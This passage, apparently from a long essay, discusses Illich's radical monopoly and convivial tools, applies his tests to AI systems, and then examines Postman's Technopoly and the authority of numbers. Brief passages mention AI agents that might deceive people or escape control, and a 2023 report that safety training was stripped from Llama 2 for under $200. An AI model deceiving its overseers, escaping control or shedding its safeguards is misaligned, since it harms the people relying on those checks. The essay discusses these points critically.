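The shop that moved away illustrates what Illich called radical monopoly, in which one type of product takes control of how people can meet a need and excludes what they used to do for themselves. Coca-Cola might have a commercial monopoly on soft drinks in Nicaragua, but a thirsty person there can still drink water. The monopoly would become radical only if people could no longer quench their thirst without a Coke.

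Competition, the usual remedy for a commercial monopoly, is therefore not enough. Reason's *Political Nemesis* compares Illich with the economist Milton Friedman, who argued that doctors had used state licensing to gain control of most of the market for health care. More competition would give patients cheaper doctors, but Illich wanted people to regain the ability to care for themselves and one another, which cheaper doctors would not necessarily restore.

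Radical monopoly also differs from a network effect, in which a product becomes more useful to each user as more people join. Telephones have a network effect, and Illich approved of them. Someone who refuses a telephone is no worse off as long as she can still write or visit. But if a clinic closes its front desk and takes appointments only by phone, the telephone has begun to acquire a radical monopoly. Cars can have a radical monopoly without a network effect, since each extra driver makes the road worse for the others.

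Not every kind of dependence is a radical monopoly. A diabetic depends completely on manufactured insulin, but nobody could ever make it at home, so it replaced no earlier skill. In Mexico, by contrast, families a generation before Illich wrote handled nearly everything at a funeral except digging the grave and blessing the body. Funeral homes then gained control of new cemeteries and sold complete packages, and legislators were moving to make using an undertaker compulsory.

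A radical monopoly can arise without anyone planning it. Illich wrote that many people in Latin America went barefoot or wore good sandals made by local artisans, and that this did not hinder them until schools, employers and public offices in some countries began to turn away the barefoot. People then needed the shoe industry's product to get a job, though Illich pointed out that the industry had not conspired with anyone.

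### Walking, schooling and the Dutch bicycle

Illich said that cars had practically ruled out walking and cycling in Los Angeles. In 1925, the city restricted where people could cross the street, and for decades it required new buildings to provide parking. Researchers estimated in 2015 that parking took up 14 per cent of the incorporated land in Los Angeles County. Parking pushes destinations apart, so even someone who refuses to drive has to travel farther because of other people's cars. The monopoly is incomplete, because roughly one household in eight in the city has no car, but those households face long walks and waits for buses.

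Schools have no radical monopoly over learning, since people still learn to cook, speak languages and write software without a teacher. They come closer to having one over access to jobs. Researchers at Harvard Business School reported in 2017 that two-thirds of American advertisements for production supervisors required a college degree, although only 16 per cent of the people doing the job had one. People without degrees could evidently do the work but often could not apply for it. Employers can drop such requirements, as the state of Maryland did in 2022 for thousands of its jobs.

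Cycling survived as an alternative to the car in the Netherlands. Dutch people had been giving it up since the 1950s as they bought cars, and in 1971 more than 3,000 people died on the roads, over 400 of them children. Parents campaigned under the slogan "Stop the Child Murder". The oil crisis of 1973 strengthened their case, and over the following decades governments built separate cycle paths and slowed traffic in residential streets. The Dutch now make more than a quarter of their trips by bicycle, although the country has about one car for every two inhabitants.

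Whether cars establish a radical monopoly depends on how much of the street people give them and whether a child can still ride safely to school, not just on how many cars there are. This fits Illich's definition, but it makes the monopoly a less inevitable result of industrialization than he often suggested.

### Six ways to lose the balance

Illich attributed six threats to tools that have grown too large. The first is biological degradation, industry's damage to the environment people live in. The second, radical monopoly, upsets the balance between what people do for themselves and what they get ready-made. Overprogramming upsets this balance in learning, as people come to rely on instruction for what they used to pick up by living among others. One of his examples is the poor Latin American family that could build its own house but cannot get a permit without an architect's plan.

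The fourth threat, polarization, concentrates power in fewer hands. Illich described a Guatemalan building site where only the engineer had air conditioning and flew to the capital, because everyone considered his time so valuable. The fifth, obsolescence, is change so fast that precedent stops being a guide. Courts, for instance, judge new cases by old ones, which is of little use when circumstances never recur. The last threat, frustration, is essentially counterproductivity, in which a tool defeats its own purpose. Illich thought this happened at a much lower level of power than the other five threats, which is why he wanted to limit vehicles to about the speed of a bicycle.

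He kept the six separate because a remedy for one can worsen another. Pollution controls clean the air, but if they make cars expensive, they also turn driving into a privilege. Clean electricity, shared fairly, could still leave people unable to do much for themselves. Correcting a technology's most visible fault may therefore not be enough to repair it.

### What has happened since 1973

*Medical Nemesis 40 years on* quotes the opening claim of Illich's book: "The medical establishment has become a major threat to health." The New York Review of Books found his statistics "not very full" but his rhetoric "vivid". Later events have contradicted several of his statements. He said the life expectancy of adult American men had begun to fall, and he expected it to fall further. In *Medical Nemesis*, he noted that of every 100 American men who turned 45, only 90 lived to 55, compared with 95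 in Sweden. By 2019, the American figure was also about 95. He also wrote in 1973 that feeding the hungry would increase starvation by 1985, but over the next four decades the undernourished share of people in poor countries fell by more than half.

About one child in seven worldwide died before the age of five in the early 1970s, and fewer than one in 25 did by 2022. Much of that gain came from vaccines and from a mixture of sugar, salt and water that a parent can give to a child with diarrhoea. Illich's critique of medicine is partly compatible with this gain, because he accepted inoculation, sanitation and primary care, and wanted more of the simple remedies that people could use themselves.

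The reply does not cover heart disease. Earl Ford and colleagues estimated in 2007 that medical treatments accounted for nearly half of the fall in American deaths from coronary disease between 1980 and 2000. Those gains depended heavily on the kind of professional medicine that Illich thought had passed its second watershed.

Opioids are the best case for Illich's argument about medicine. In *Medical Nemesis*, he warned that people were losing the ability to live with pain and coming to depend on professionals to manage every discomfort. From the late 1990s, American doctors prescribed opioids widely for long-term pain. Many patients became addicted, and overdoses helped lower male life expectancy slightly between 2014 and 2017. One part of medicine can evidently become counterproductive while medicine as a whole still does more good than harm.

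The evidence for Illich's claim that schooling had become an obstacle to learning is mixed. Worldwide adult literacy rose from roughly two-thirds in the mid-1970s to 87 per cent around 2020, which is hard to reconcile with the claim. Yet in India in 2022, when nearly every child was enrolled, a large household survey found that fewer than half of fifth-grade pupils could read a second-grade text. Illich was right that attending school is not the same as learning, but he did not show that children like these would read better without school.

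### Where the threshold lies

Illich's theory depends on a point beyond which growth does harm, but he was vague about where it lay. He put it at 15 miles an hour for traffic in one place and allowed motor vehicles up to 25 in another. He also said that passenger trains reached their best balance of cost and time in the mid-nineteenth century, when by his own account an express could reach 60 miles an hour. He gave no figure for schools or hospitals.

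Illich held that analysis could find only a rough range for the threshold at which an institution becomes harmful, and that each community had to choose its own limit. This is reasonable up to a point, because a town can set a speed limit without knowing the exact speed at which streets become dangerous. But if the threshold is defined only as the point where harm begins, no evidence could show that an institution has grown without crossing it, so anyone who uses the idea needs to say in advance what would count as harm.

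The Dutch evidence suggests that it is a mistake to look for a single top speed. Trains and motorway traffic in the Netherlands travel at several times the speed of a bicycle without forcing cyclists off the streets. *Tools for Conviviality* accepts fast travel between cities as long as it does not impose the same speed on every other route. Inside towns, Illich's speed limit looks more sensible than it did in 1973. In December 2023, Amsterdam lowered the limit on most of its streets to 30 kilometres an hour (19 miles an hour).

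### Who would pay for doing without specialists

A healthy person with time and friends can do without many professional services, but someone in obstructed labour needs a surgeon quickly. If the hospital is 20 miles away, an ambulance takes 20 minutes at 60 miles an hour and 48 minutes at 25. Illich replied that fast vehicles had moved clinics out of walking distance in the first place. He was probably right in some places, but a local clinic cannot always provide surgery.

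Illich did not want to abolish specialists. He allowed "judiciously selected complex services" and motor transport for the sick and the old. He also pointed out that the poor already went without such services, because governments in poor countries spent most of their health budgets on a treatment system that most citizens could not reach. His model was China's barefoot doctors, farm workers who took short courses in hygiene and basic medicine and treated their neighbours. He wondered whether the medical profession would absorb them as its lowest rank. In 1985, the Chinese government abolished the title and required barefoot doctors to pass an examination to become "village doctors".

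Mozambique offers better evidence for Illich's belief that professions restrict work that others could do. From 1984, its government trained medical assistants to perform surgery, and a study published in 2007 found that they did about nine-tenths of the major obstetric operations in district hospitals. Comparisons found that their caesareans had similar results to those performed by doctors. But the assistants trained for three years and operated in hospitals with manufactured drugs and equipment. The poor would lose this specialized support if a country took Illich's broader attack on medicine literally.

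### Limits set by law

Illich and Ellul agreed that experts would not restrain the system that employed them. Illich predicted that specialists, if left to set the limits, would set them just below the point at which the public revolts. But he disagreed with Ellul about what citizens could do. He thought courts and legislatures had served industrial growth for generations, but that people could still use the same procedures to limit it. A lawsuit puts a citizen and a corporation on formally equal terms, and he saw nothing in most constitutions to stop a legislature from capping productivity or professional privilege.

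Ellul would have suspected that judges and legislators had already adopted the standards of technique. Illich conceded that most of them had. He expected change to come through a crisis in which people would suddenly lose confidence in their major institutions. He wanted groups of citizens to be ready with an explanation and a programme.

That general crisis has not come. The Dutch oil shock was a small version of it. The limits on traffic that followed have lasted half a century in a rich industrial country, which is hard to explain with Ellul's theory. But those limits came through street plans and local campaigns, while people kept buying cars and trusting hospitals. Illich warned that piecemeal reforms, such as safer cars, could strengthen a radical monopoly by making it more tolerable. The Dutch reforms instead weakened the car's monopoly, because they protected people outside cars as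 well as those in them.

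## Convivial tools as design criteria for AI

Illich also described the tools he would keep. He called them convivial, taking the word from its Spanish cognate rather than from the English sense of tipsy good cheer. A convivial tool lets people pursue their own purposes, whereas an industrial tool lets its designers decide what others will want from it. In one short passage, Illich gives what amounts to seven tests. A tool is convivial to the extent that it passes them:

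1. Anybody can use it easily.
2. People can use it as often or as seldom as they like.
3. The user chooses the purpose.
4. One person's use does not stop another from using it equally.
5. The user needs no certificate.
6. Its existence puts nobody under an obligation to use it.
7. It lets the user "express his meaning in action".

The second and sixth tests are similar but distinct, because someone may be free to leave her phone in a drawer all week and still need it to log in to her bank.

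Illich used the telephone as his example of a convivial tool. Anyone with a coin could ring anyone else, and no official could decide what they said. Telephone networks are large, complicated and centrally run, so a tool can be all three and still be convivial. Illich also warned against applying the tests mechanically. He thought a convivial society could keep some tools that fail them, provided enough others helped people pursue their own goals.

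### Four AI systems

The tests give very different results for four ways of using AI. The judgments in this table are rough, and some depend on the details.

| Test | Open-weight model at home | Hosted chatbot | Coding agent required at work | AI as the only route to a service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for anybody | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| As often or seldom as desired | Yes | Mostly | No | No |
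| User's own purpose | Yes | Mostly | Partly | No |
| Leaves others equally free to use it | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly |
| No certificate | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Varies |
| No obligation | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Expresses the user's meaning | Varies | Varies | Varies | Partly |

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes, so anyone can download and run it. The user can retrain it for a task the developer never thought of, and nobody meters her use. The main obstacle is hardware. Compressed to half a byte per weight, as is common, a model with 8 billion weights needs about 4 gigabytes of memory and runs on an ordinary laptop. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion weights and needs about 500 gigabytes at the same compression.

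A hosted chatbot runs on the provider's computers, and anyone who can type can use it. But users share those computers, and in March 2025 OpenAI temporarily limited image generation because demand had overloaded its processors. The provider can also change the tool suddenly. That August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, to which many users had become attached, and restored it for paying subscribers within days after users complained. None of the seven tests quite covers this, though Illich wrote elsewhere in the book that people should have tools "least controlled by others".

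A coding agent writes, runs and corrects software with little step-by-step instruction. In 2025, Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, gave his engineers about a week to start using AI coding tools and fired some who had no good reason for not doing so. A program that a hobbyist uses by choice can therefore fail the second and sixth tests when an employer requires it. Illich thought this kind of institutional abuse changes a tool no more than murder changes a knife. But he also counted rules as tools, so it makes sense to judge the program and the employer's rule separately.

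A tool's design can't always be separated from an employer's mandate to use it. *Convivial Fabrication* cites the historian David Noble's account of computer-controlled machine tools, whose designers meant to shift control from skilled machinists to managers. Similarly, a coding agent that reports each engineer's usage to the employer has part of the mandate built into it.

The fourth system might be a chatbot at a benefits office that has closed its counter and phone line. A claimant who needs money has to use it, for a purpose the office has defined, and perhaps only after proving her identity online. It may still let her explain her circumstances better than a printed form did, so it does not fail every test.

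### Where the tests conflict

A hosted chatbot is easier to use than a model run at home because a company maintains it, but maintaining it also gives the company control. A user who wants more control has to do more of the work.

Ease can also conflict with the seventh test, depending on whether users hand over the part of a task they wanted to do themselves. Illich complained that a jet pilot had become a "mere operator" guided by data a computer had digested for him. Someone who asks an agent to write and send a condolence letter has expressed very little. But a gardener who cannot program might have an agent build a plant-swapping site for her allotment society, and so express a purpose she previously had no means of carrying out.

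A convenient tool can become obligatory once nearly everyone has it, because institutions start to assume that everyone does. In November 2025, the airline Ryanair stopped accepting boarding passes printed at home and switched to passes in its phone app. Chatbots could become obligatory in the same way, and those that best pass the first test are the most likely to.

### Tools and agents

The phrase "tool AI" came from outside Illich's readership. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used it in 2012 for software that works out an answer and shows it to a person, who then decides what to do. One of his examples was Google Maps, which calculates a route but does not drive the car, whereas an agent would also carry out the plan.

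O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) connect this distinction with Illich in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They write from post-growth economics, which rejects GDP growth as a goal for wealthy countries. They argue that AI can be convivial when it works as a tool, but not when it acts as an agent that reduces human autonomy. They favour specialized systems and the "scientist AI" proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, which would explain the world without acting in it. They also prefer these systems for safety reasons, since agents might deceive people or escape their control.

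The safety case may be sound, but the distinction between tools and agents does not match Illich's tests. A program that scores job applicants takes no action, so it is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, yet the applicants cannot refuse it. A blind person might choose to use an agent for her own purpose, to fill in a badly designed web form, and she could stop it whenever she liked. Her agent is more convivial by Illich's tests than the scoring program.

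A common objection is that agents will outcompete tools anyway. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that people slow a system down and that a system able to choose its own calculations and experiments also learns more. If a person takes 30 seconds to approve each step of a 100-step task, approval takes 50 minutes. An agent that needs only a ten-minute check at the end saves 40 minutes. A firm whose rivals use such agents will find it hard to keep the slower tool, which is again the conditional version of Ellul's automatism.

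O'Neill and colleagues propose changing the economy through limits on computing and energy, not-for-profit ownership of AI laboratories, and perhaps an international research body modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. These measures could weaken the rivalry, but anyone with enough political power to enact them could probably restrict agents directly.

A more modest reply is that many uses of AI are not competitive. Someone learning Welsh loses nothing by going step by step. Checking can also save time at work. The agent in the example saves about 33 hours over fifty tasks, so approving every step is worthwhile if it prevents one error that would take longer than that to fix.

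### Effects on other people

A tool can suit its user and still harm her relationships. Illich's tests could easily miss this because they mostly concern the individual user. *Convivial Conversational Agents* considers this problem in dementia care. One care scheme needs a case officer for every 40 patients, or about 25,000 for the nearly one million people with dementia in the UK. The authors doubt that the health service could find or pay for so many, so they are experimenting with software that talks to patients and answers urgent questions. They worry that relatives and carers might then talk to patients less.

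The authors know of no measure of conviviality in Illich's terms. They suggest questionnaires from self-determination theory, a psychological theory that bases well-being on autonomy, competence and close relationships. They acknowledge that individuals answer these questionnaires about themselves, so the results cannot show what has happened to a family. Another problem is that the theory defines autonomy as willingness, so a patient who gladly talks to the software could score well even after the last visiting nurse had gone. Illich would have asked whether the patient could still choose the nurse.

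Their advice to designers is closer to Illich. They say some problems may not call for technology at all, and point to India and Brazil, where health services trained local people as community health workers.

In *Normativity and Productivism*, Seron and Fynes (2026) examine AI translation of sign language and worry most about software that replaces human interpreters instead of working alongside them. They expect that Deaf people will simplify their signing to suit the machine and that hearing people will feel excused from learning to sign.

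Part of their case concerns data. One collection of British Sign Language records informal conversations between people from different regions. They say its more popular successor contains only hearing interpreters signing formally for broadcasts. A translation system trained on the successor may treat a regional sign as a mistake, in which case it would fail the first test for the people it was meant to help.

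Seron and Fynes base their prediction on philosophical argument, and they call for Deaf-led research into how the tools work in practice. They also describe a better arrangement in the app Be My Eyes, which connects blind and partially sighted people with sighted volunteers and now lets them choose AI instead. It will pass the sixth test as long as there are enough volunteers, but there could be too few if users rarely called them.

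### Whether users must understand the tool

Beinsteiner (2020) argues in *Conviviality, the Internet, and AI* that Illich wanted above all to limit technology to what its users could understand. If only experts can build or repair a tool, they gain power over everyone else. Free software avoids much of this problem because anyone may read the code, and people who cannot program can still help debate what it should do. Beinsteiner thinks self-learning algorithms are worse because even their developers cannot fully reconstruct what the system has learned.

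He uses the sociologist Jenna Burrell's three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm works: a company may keep it secret, most people cannot read code, and a trained system may sort things in ways that match no human reasoning. Publishing a model's weights solves only the secrecy problem, and only partly, because many developers who do so withhold the training data. Users can still alter a model they do not understand by training it on new examples, much as gardeners bred roses before anyone knew about genes.

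Illich called the telephone network convivial, although its users did not understand the exchange. In *Conviviality for Digital Degrowth*, Quinton and Stefani point out that the network of the 1970s was closed and that its users could not reprogram it. They ask whether Illich was simply wrong, or whether a closed system can be convivial if its service is simple enough.

The likely answer is that a telephone exchange connects a call without judging the caller. Someone refused a loan needs to know why, but someone who uses a model to draft a letter can read and change the draft. Beinsteiner concludes only that society should not use machine learning for socially relevant decisions while its reasoning remains opaque. That condition still applies. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced parts of the computation inside one of the company's models, but reported satisfying insight for only about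 a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Misuse of open models

A model that anyone can use for any purpose is also available to criminals. In 2023, Pranav Gade and colleagues reported that they had removed the safety training from a version of Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 for less than $200. A developer who learns that such a model is being misused cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

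Illich would have limited a person's access to tools where that access conflicted with someone else's equal freedom. He could therefore have consistently opposed publishing an AI model that let one person harm thousands.

Such models are hard to identify in advance. It helps to compare what a person could do with a new model to what the same person could already do with a search engine and the models already in circulation. By that standard, another small model for laptops may add little risk, while a much more capable one might add a great deal. But keeping the capable model closed concentrates power in the company that runs it, a danger Illich warned of with his idea of polarization.

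### Convivial to use, industrial to make

Even an AI model that runs on a home computer is trained in a data centre. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million hours of processor time. A user can copy such a model and run it for as long as she likes, but she can't make its successor. Quinton and Stefani object more generally that computers and vaccines need a large industrial base, so a movement that insists on autonomy could cut itself off from both. Jean Robert, who worked with Illich for many years, thought a convivial tool should draw on the user's own physical strength, which would rule out computers.

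Illich's own text is less strict. A bicycle needs a steelworks, and he expected that some countries would not generate their electricity in back yards, at least during a transition. But he did require that, when people make tools, nobody's ability to express himself in work should depend on someone else's "enforced labor", enforced learning or enforced consumption.

This condition is more useful than asking how big the factory is. It draws attention to the people who label training data, many of whom do insecure work in poorer countries, as O'Neill and colleagues note. It also applies to signers when companies use their recordings without paying them. "Enforced" may be too strong for badly paid work, but a developer can find out who did the work and on what terms.

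Another way to handle the objection is to judge how a technology is made separately from how it is used. *Exploring Design To Environment Methods Though Grassroots Initiatives* (Rio and Tyl, 2021) includes Andrea Vetter's matrix of convivial technology among methods for sustainable design. The matrix, published in 2018, is used to assess how a technology affects relationships and living things, how accessible and adaptable it is, and whether it suits its setting. These criteria are applied to its materials, production, use and infrastructure. An open-weight model might do well on access in use and badly on access in production. The matrix does not combine these results, so people still have to decide how to weigh them.

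### What designers can check and what needs a law

Designers can check several of Illich's criteria before they release a system. They can watch people of different ages and abilities try it without help, record which uses it blocks, and make sure users can take their files elsewhere. For office software, Quinton and Stefani propose that people be able to interrupt or undo any automated step and disconnect the system without harm. A company could test disconnection by switching the system off for a day, which would also show whether the staff still knew how to do the work.

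The sixth test is different because inspecting a piece of software doesn't show whether people have to use it. That depends on what else is available, as with the clinic that takes appointments only by phone. A designer can make a handover to a person possible but can't guarantee that someone will be available.

Companies sometimes keep a human alternative voluntarily. Klarna, a Swedish payments company that had boasted of how many customer service agents its AI could replace, said in 2025 that customers would always be able to reach a person. But a company can withdraw such a promise when it wants to save money. Spain passed a law in December 2025 that requires large companies to let customers speak to a person on request. European data protection law gives people some rights to human review when a computer alone makes a decision that seriously affects them, but it does not require companies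 to let customers speak to a person.

Workplace mandates also need a collective remedy, since an engineer who refuses alone may lose her job. In Germany, elected works councils have a say when an employer introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour, which would cover a coding agent that logs each person's use. Designers and users should not decide alone which models are too dangerous to publish, or how much electricity to use for training, because these decisions affect people who will never use the models.

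A law that keeps an alternative open also costs money, and the cost per visit rises as more people choose the machine. If a benefits office spends £200,000 a year on a counter and visits fall from 20,000 to 2,000, each visit costs £100 instead of £10. Illich's tests give a reason to value those 2,000 visits, but the public still has to decide whether to pay for them.

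## Postman on technopoly and the authority of numbers

A council deciding whether to keep a staffed counter open can easily work out what each visit costs. It has no comparable figure for what a claimant gains by explaining herself to a person, so it may ignore that benefit. In *Technopoly*, Postman (1992) argued that Americans had come to trust what they could measure over what they could judge. He named Ellul and Illich among those who had made the case against technology before him, but he put more of the blame on people's beliefs.

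According to kottke.org's *posts about Neil Postman*, Postman told an audience in 1998 that every new technology has a disadvantage for each advantage, and that these are never distributed evenly across a population.

### Who may judge a tool

Postman sorted cultures into three types. In a tool-using culture, religion or custom determines which tools are acceptable and how people may use them. In a technocracy, such as nineteenth-century Britain or America, invention drives society and threatens tradition, but people still take tradition seriously enough to criticize machines in its name. In a technopoly, people stop seeing that the older standards apply, even though nobody has banned them, and judge a technology only by technical standards such as efficiency.

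Postman thought three inventions prepared the way for technocracy: the mechanical clock, the printing press and the telescope. Monks developed the clock to keep their seven daily prayers on time. By his account, Charles V of France ordered Paris in 1370 to follow the hourly bells of his palace clock, and the churches had to comply, so business took precedence over the hours of prayer. Gutenberg was a devout Catholic, but his press gave Luther's followers Bibles they could interpret without a priest.

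Postman considered the telescope the most important of the three. Galileo used what he had seen through it to argue that theologians should not give opinions about nature. He compared them to a despot who prescribes medicine without being a doctor. The Church could still tell people how to live, but it lost the authority to say what was true about the heavens. Postman saw this separation of moral from factual questions as one of the pillars of technocracy.

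Postman dated the start of technopoly to a hearing on American railway rates in the autumn of 1910. The lawyer Louis Brandeis argued that the railways could pay higher wages without charging more if they adopted Frederick Taylor's scientific management. Taylor's ideas became famous, and Postman found in them the belief that calculation is always better than judgment. But he admitted that the commission refused the rate increase mostly because the railways were already making enough money, so the hearing symbolizes the change but did not cause it.

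Postman's stages are less distinct than they look, because medieval authorities could not always enforce their judgments about tools. His example of a tool-using culture in control is Pope Innocent II's twelfth-century ban on using the crossbow against Christians. The ban did not hold, and in 1199 a fellow Christian killed Richard I of England with one. Postman himself mentions that St Bernard tried to close the mills where prostitutes looked for customers, and failed because the economy needed the mills.

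### When the filters fail

Postman's explanation of technopoly starts with information. Within fifty years, the printing press had produced more than eight million books, and people needed institutions to sort what was in them. England had 34 schools in 1480 and 444 in 1660, and pupils could ignore what their curricula left out. Courts exclude hearsay for a similar reason, since a trial that admitted everything relevant would never end. Families kept certain subjects from children, and believers learned from religion which questions mattered. Postman compared these institutions to an immune system.

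Postman thought the telegraph began to overwhelm society's old filters on information in the 1840s, because newspapers could now fill their pages with distant events that readers could do nothing about. Photography, broadcasting and computers added more information. As the old filters weakened, Americans came to rely on bureaucracy, experts and technical tests. Forms reduce a person's situation to a few boxes, and tests reduce an ability to a score. Experts each sift one field, but Postman complained that they now claimed authority over matters such as friendship and raising children, in which nobody can be an expert. A bureaucracy excludes whatever slows it down, rather than applying a theory of justice as a court does when it excludes hearsay. The technical filters also generate more forms and scores to sort.

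Postman's evidence that the flood of information has made people more credulous is thin. He used to tell colleagues about an invented study in which people lost weight by eating chocolate éclairs three times a day. About two-thirds of the colleagues believed him or at least did not wholly disbelieve him, but he had no earlier group to compare them with. He also quotes George Bernard Shaw's remark that modern people are about as credulous as medieval ones, which suggests that the flood of information has made little difference.

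The British Post Office scandal is better evidence. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, after accounting software called Horizon had reported money missing. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not, and the defendants had little access to such evidence. Postman had complained that people rarely question an official who begins with "The computer shows", and in this case the courts failed to question it too. But in 2019 a High Court judge examined the software and found it unreliable, so the courts did eventually filter out bad information.

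Girdham observes in *Neil Postman's 'Technopoly'* that people now often cite Postman when they discuss AI. His warning about the computer's authority probably applies most directly, since an official can deflect responsibility onto a model's answer as easily as onto a printout.

### From a quality to a ranking

Postman used the term "invisible technologies" for procedures that work like machines but do not look like them. A question is an example, because its form helps determine the answer. A student who does not know when Thomas Jefferson died has a one-in-four chance of being right if the question offers four dates. Other examples are the fifteen-week university course, the opinion poll and the exam grade.

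Postman wrote that grading began at Cambridge in 1792, when a tutor named William Farish suggested giving students' papers a mark. This is doubtful, because the historian Christopher Stray found the evidence for Farish's role unpersuasive. Farish was also less obscure than Postman supposed, since he later held two professorships at Cambridge and published rules for isometric drawing, which engineers still use. But Postman's argument does not depend on who invented grades, because it is about how they affect people's thinking.

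Following the historians Keith Hoskin and Richard Macve, Postman traced modern management to the US Military Academy, where Sylvanus Thayer introduced numerical marks and regular written reports from 1817. Two of Thayer's graduates took this approach to an armoury and a railway, and managers learned to run a business by its figures without watching the work.

Postman's argument against such numbers has four steps, taken largely from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). People start with a word such as "intelligence", which covers many abilities, and treat it as the name of a single thing in the head. A tester gives that thing a number. People then use the numbers to rank everyone on a single scale. Finally, a school or an employer lets the ranking replace its own judgment of the person, and forgets that somebody chose what the test would count. By Postman's account,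 the psychologist Lewis Terman estimated the IQs of dead people and put Copernicus between 100 and 110.

An intelligence score can be useful even if intelligence is not a thing. The inflation rate is not a thing either, but a pensioner can still learn from it what is happening to her savings. Psychologists can also point out that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and that the scores predict school results moderately well. Postman quotes E. L. Thorndike, who had spent his career on such tests and admitted that nobody knew just what they measured. But doctors used fever as a sign of illness long before they could explain it.

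The ranking is harder to defend. Suppose Ann scores 90 for solving problems and 60 for writing, while Ben scores 70 and 78. Ann leads by 75 to 74 if the two skills count equally, but Ben leads by 74.8 to 72 if writing counts for 60 per cent. More accurate tests would not show which weighting is right, because that depends on what the school values.

Postman objected that opinion polls treat an opinion as something already inside a person, when people form opinions by learning and arguing. He also objected that pollsters rarely ask what people know about the subject, and that politicians use the results to avoid deciding for themselves. He once attended a meeting at which ten consultants, eight of them pollsters, advised a group of congressmen on the country's future. None of the congressmen asked how the poll questions were worded.

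Some pollsters have since addressed part of this complaint. Between 1996 and 1998, electricity companies in Texas brought samples of their customers together for a weekend of briefings and discussion, and polled them before and after. The share willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 per cent. The result is still a percentage, but it measures what people thought after they had learned something about the subject.

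### When counting saved lives

Postman tells the story of Benjamin Rush, an eighteenth-century American physician who advised doctors to drain up to four-fifths of a patient's blood. Rush was convinced his methods cured yellow fever. Postman says the patients who recovered probably had mild cases or some other illness. He is surely right, but proving it requires comparing similar patients with and without the treatment and counting the deaths.

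Modern doctors have made mistakes like Rush's. In the 1980s, many prescribed drugs to suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack, because patients with more of these beats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress the beats, but researchers then randomly assigned about 1,500 patients to one of two such drugs or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. No doctor could have noticed this from her own practice, since some patients die after a heart attack whatever she does. Doctors who judged the drugs by the heartbeat count were also using a number, but they needed to compare death rates.

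A trial also contradicted Postman's claim that an operation to clear clogged arteries in the neck was now known to be riskier than the strokes it was meant to prevent. The author he quotes had said this only of certain patients. The North American trial, which reported in August 1991, studied people with recent symptoms and severely narrowed arteries. Within two years, 26 per cent of those who had only drug treatment suffered a stroke on the affected side, compared with 9 per cent of those who had the operation. Later results found no clear benefit for people with slight narrowing. Either operating on everyone or never operating would therefore have harmed some patients.

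Even the kind of test that Postman attacked can correct biased judgment. In 2005, a large Florida school district stopped relying on teachers and parents to nominate children for its gifted programme and began to screen every second-grade pupil. The economists David Card and Laura Giuliano found that the programme's admission rate rose by about 80 per cent for Black children and 130 per cent for Hispanic children, although the entry standard had not changed. The test could reduce bias without measuring intelligence itself, as long as it was a fairer guide than the adults' impressions.

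Postman could accept most of this. He agreed that statistics can reveal important patterns, and that institutions sometimes have no reasonable alternative to scores. But he often does not distinguish the complaint that people have chosen a bad number from the complaint that a question has no numerical answer. Looking for a better number, as the heart researchers did, can help only with the first.

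One way to separate the two complaints is to ask whether a perfect measurement would settle the matter. Perfect figures would settle whether the heart drugs killed people, but not whether a man of 85 should have the neck operation, which might prevent a stroke next year or kill him next week. That depends on what he wants from the time he has left, though he will decide better if he knows the risks. Postman was right that such questions exist, but most of his evidence, such as badly worded polls and doubtful IQ tests, supports only the weaker complaint that people choose poor numbers.

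### Scientism

Postman called ignoring this limit scientism. He meant the belief that the methods of natural science can explain human behaviour, that social science can discover how to organize society, and that faith in science can give life meaning. He borrowed the philosopher Michael Oakeshott's distinction between a blink, which physiology can explain, and a wink, which depends on what the person means by it. He concluded that social research is a form of storytelling, closer to the novel than to physics, and never discovers anything.

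This goes too far, as his discussion of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments shows. About 65 per cent of Milgram's subjects kept giving what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. Postman thought that nearly everyone except psychiatrists already knew people would obey. But Milgram had also asked students and other adults how they would behave, and they too expected to refuse. Postman also felt "quite sure" that the results would have been different if the subjects had first read Hannah Arendt's book on Adolf Eichmann, who organized the transport of Jews to the death camps. That is a prediction about human behaviour that an experiment could test.

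### Nostalgia and the American case

Chopra, in *Neil Postman On Disguised Technologies, And The Night Class*, calls the book "sometimes curiously conservative". The description is understandable, since Postman writes warmly of the medieval priest who could explain the meaning of a death. Postman says that he is not arguing for fundamentalism, and that most people in that world were poor and powerless. His argument requires only that a society have some standard other than efficiency.

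But the older authorities were often unfair as well as comforting. Before Britain introduced open competition for most civil service posts in 1870, many of these posts went to people with the right connections. A clever applicant without a patron had good reason to prefer being judged by an exam. Anyone who wants to replace scores with judgment therefore has to say whose judgment to use.

Postman's evidence also comes largely from one country, because he thought the United States was the only technopoly. He does make one useful comparison with England. American surgeons performed six times as many heart bypass operations per head as English ones, although life expectancy in the two countries was about the same. Both countries had the same technology, so different beliefs about it could explain the gap. But Postman also mentions that American insurers paid doctors for procedures and that doctors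 feared lawsuits, which would encourage surgery whatever anyone believed. In 1973, the physician John Wennberg reported that surgeons in one part of Vermont removed tonsils more than ten times as often as surgeons in another, a difference that a national faith in technology can't explain.

Postman has the same difficulty with families, schools and churches. They lost influence while information multiplied, but divorce laws, migration and women's employment were changing too, and he does little to separate the causes. He could say he was telling a story with a moral purpose, as he thought all social researchers do. That might excuse the missing evidence if he only wanted to warn people, but he also offers a remedy, which may not work if he is wrong about the cause.

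### The loving resistance fighter

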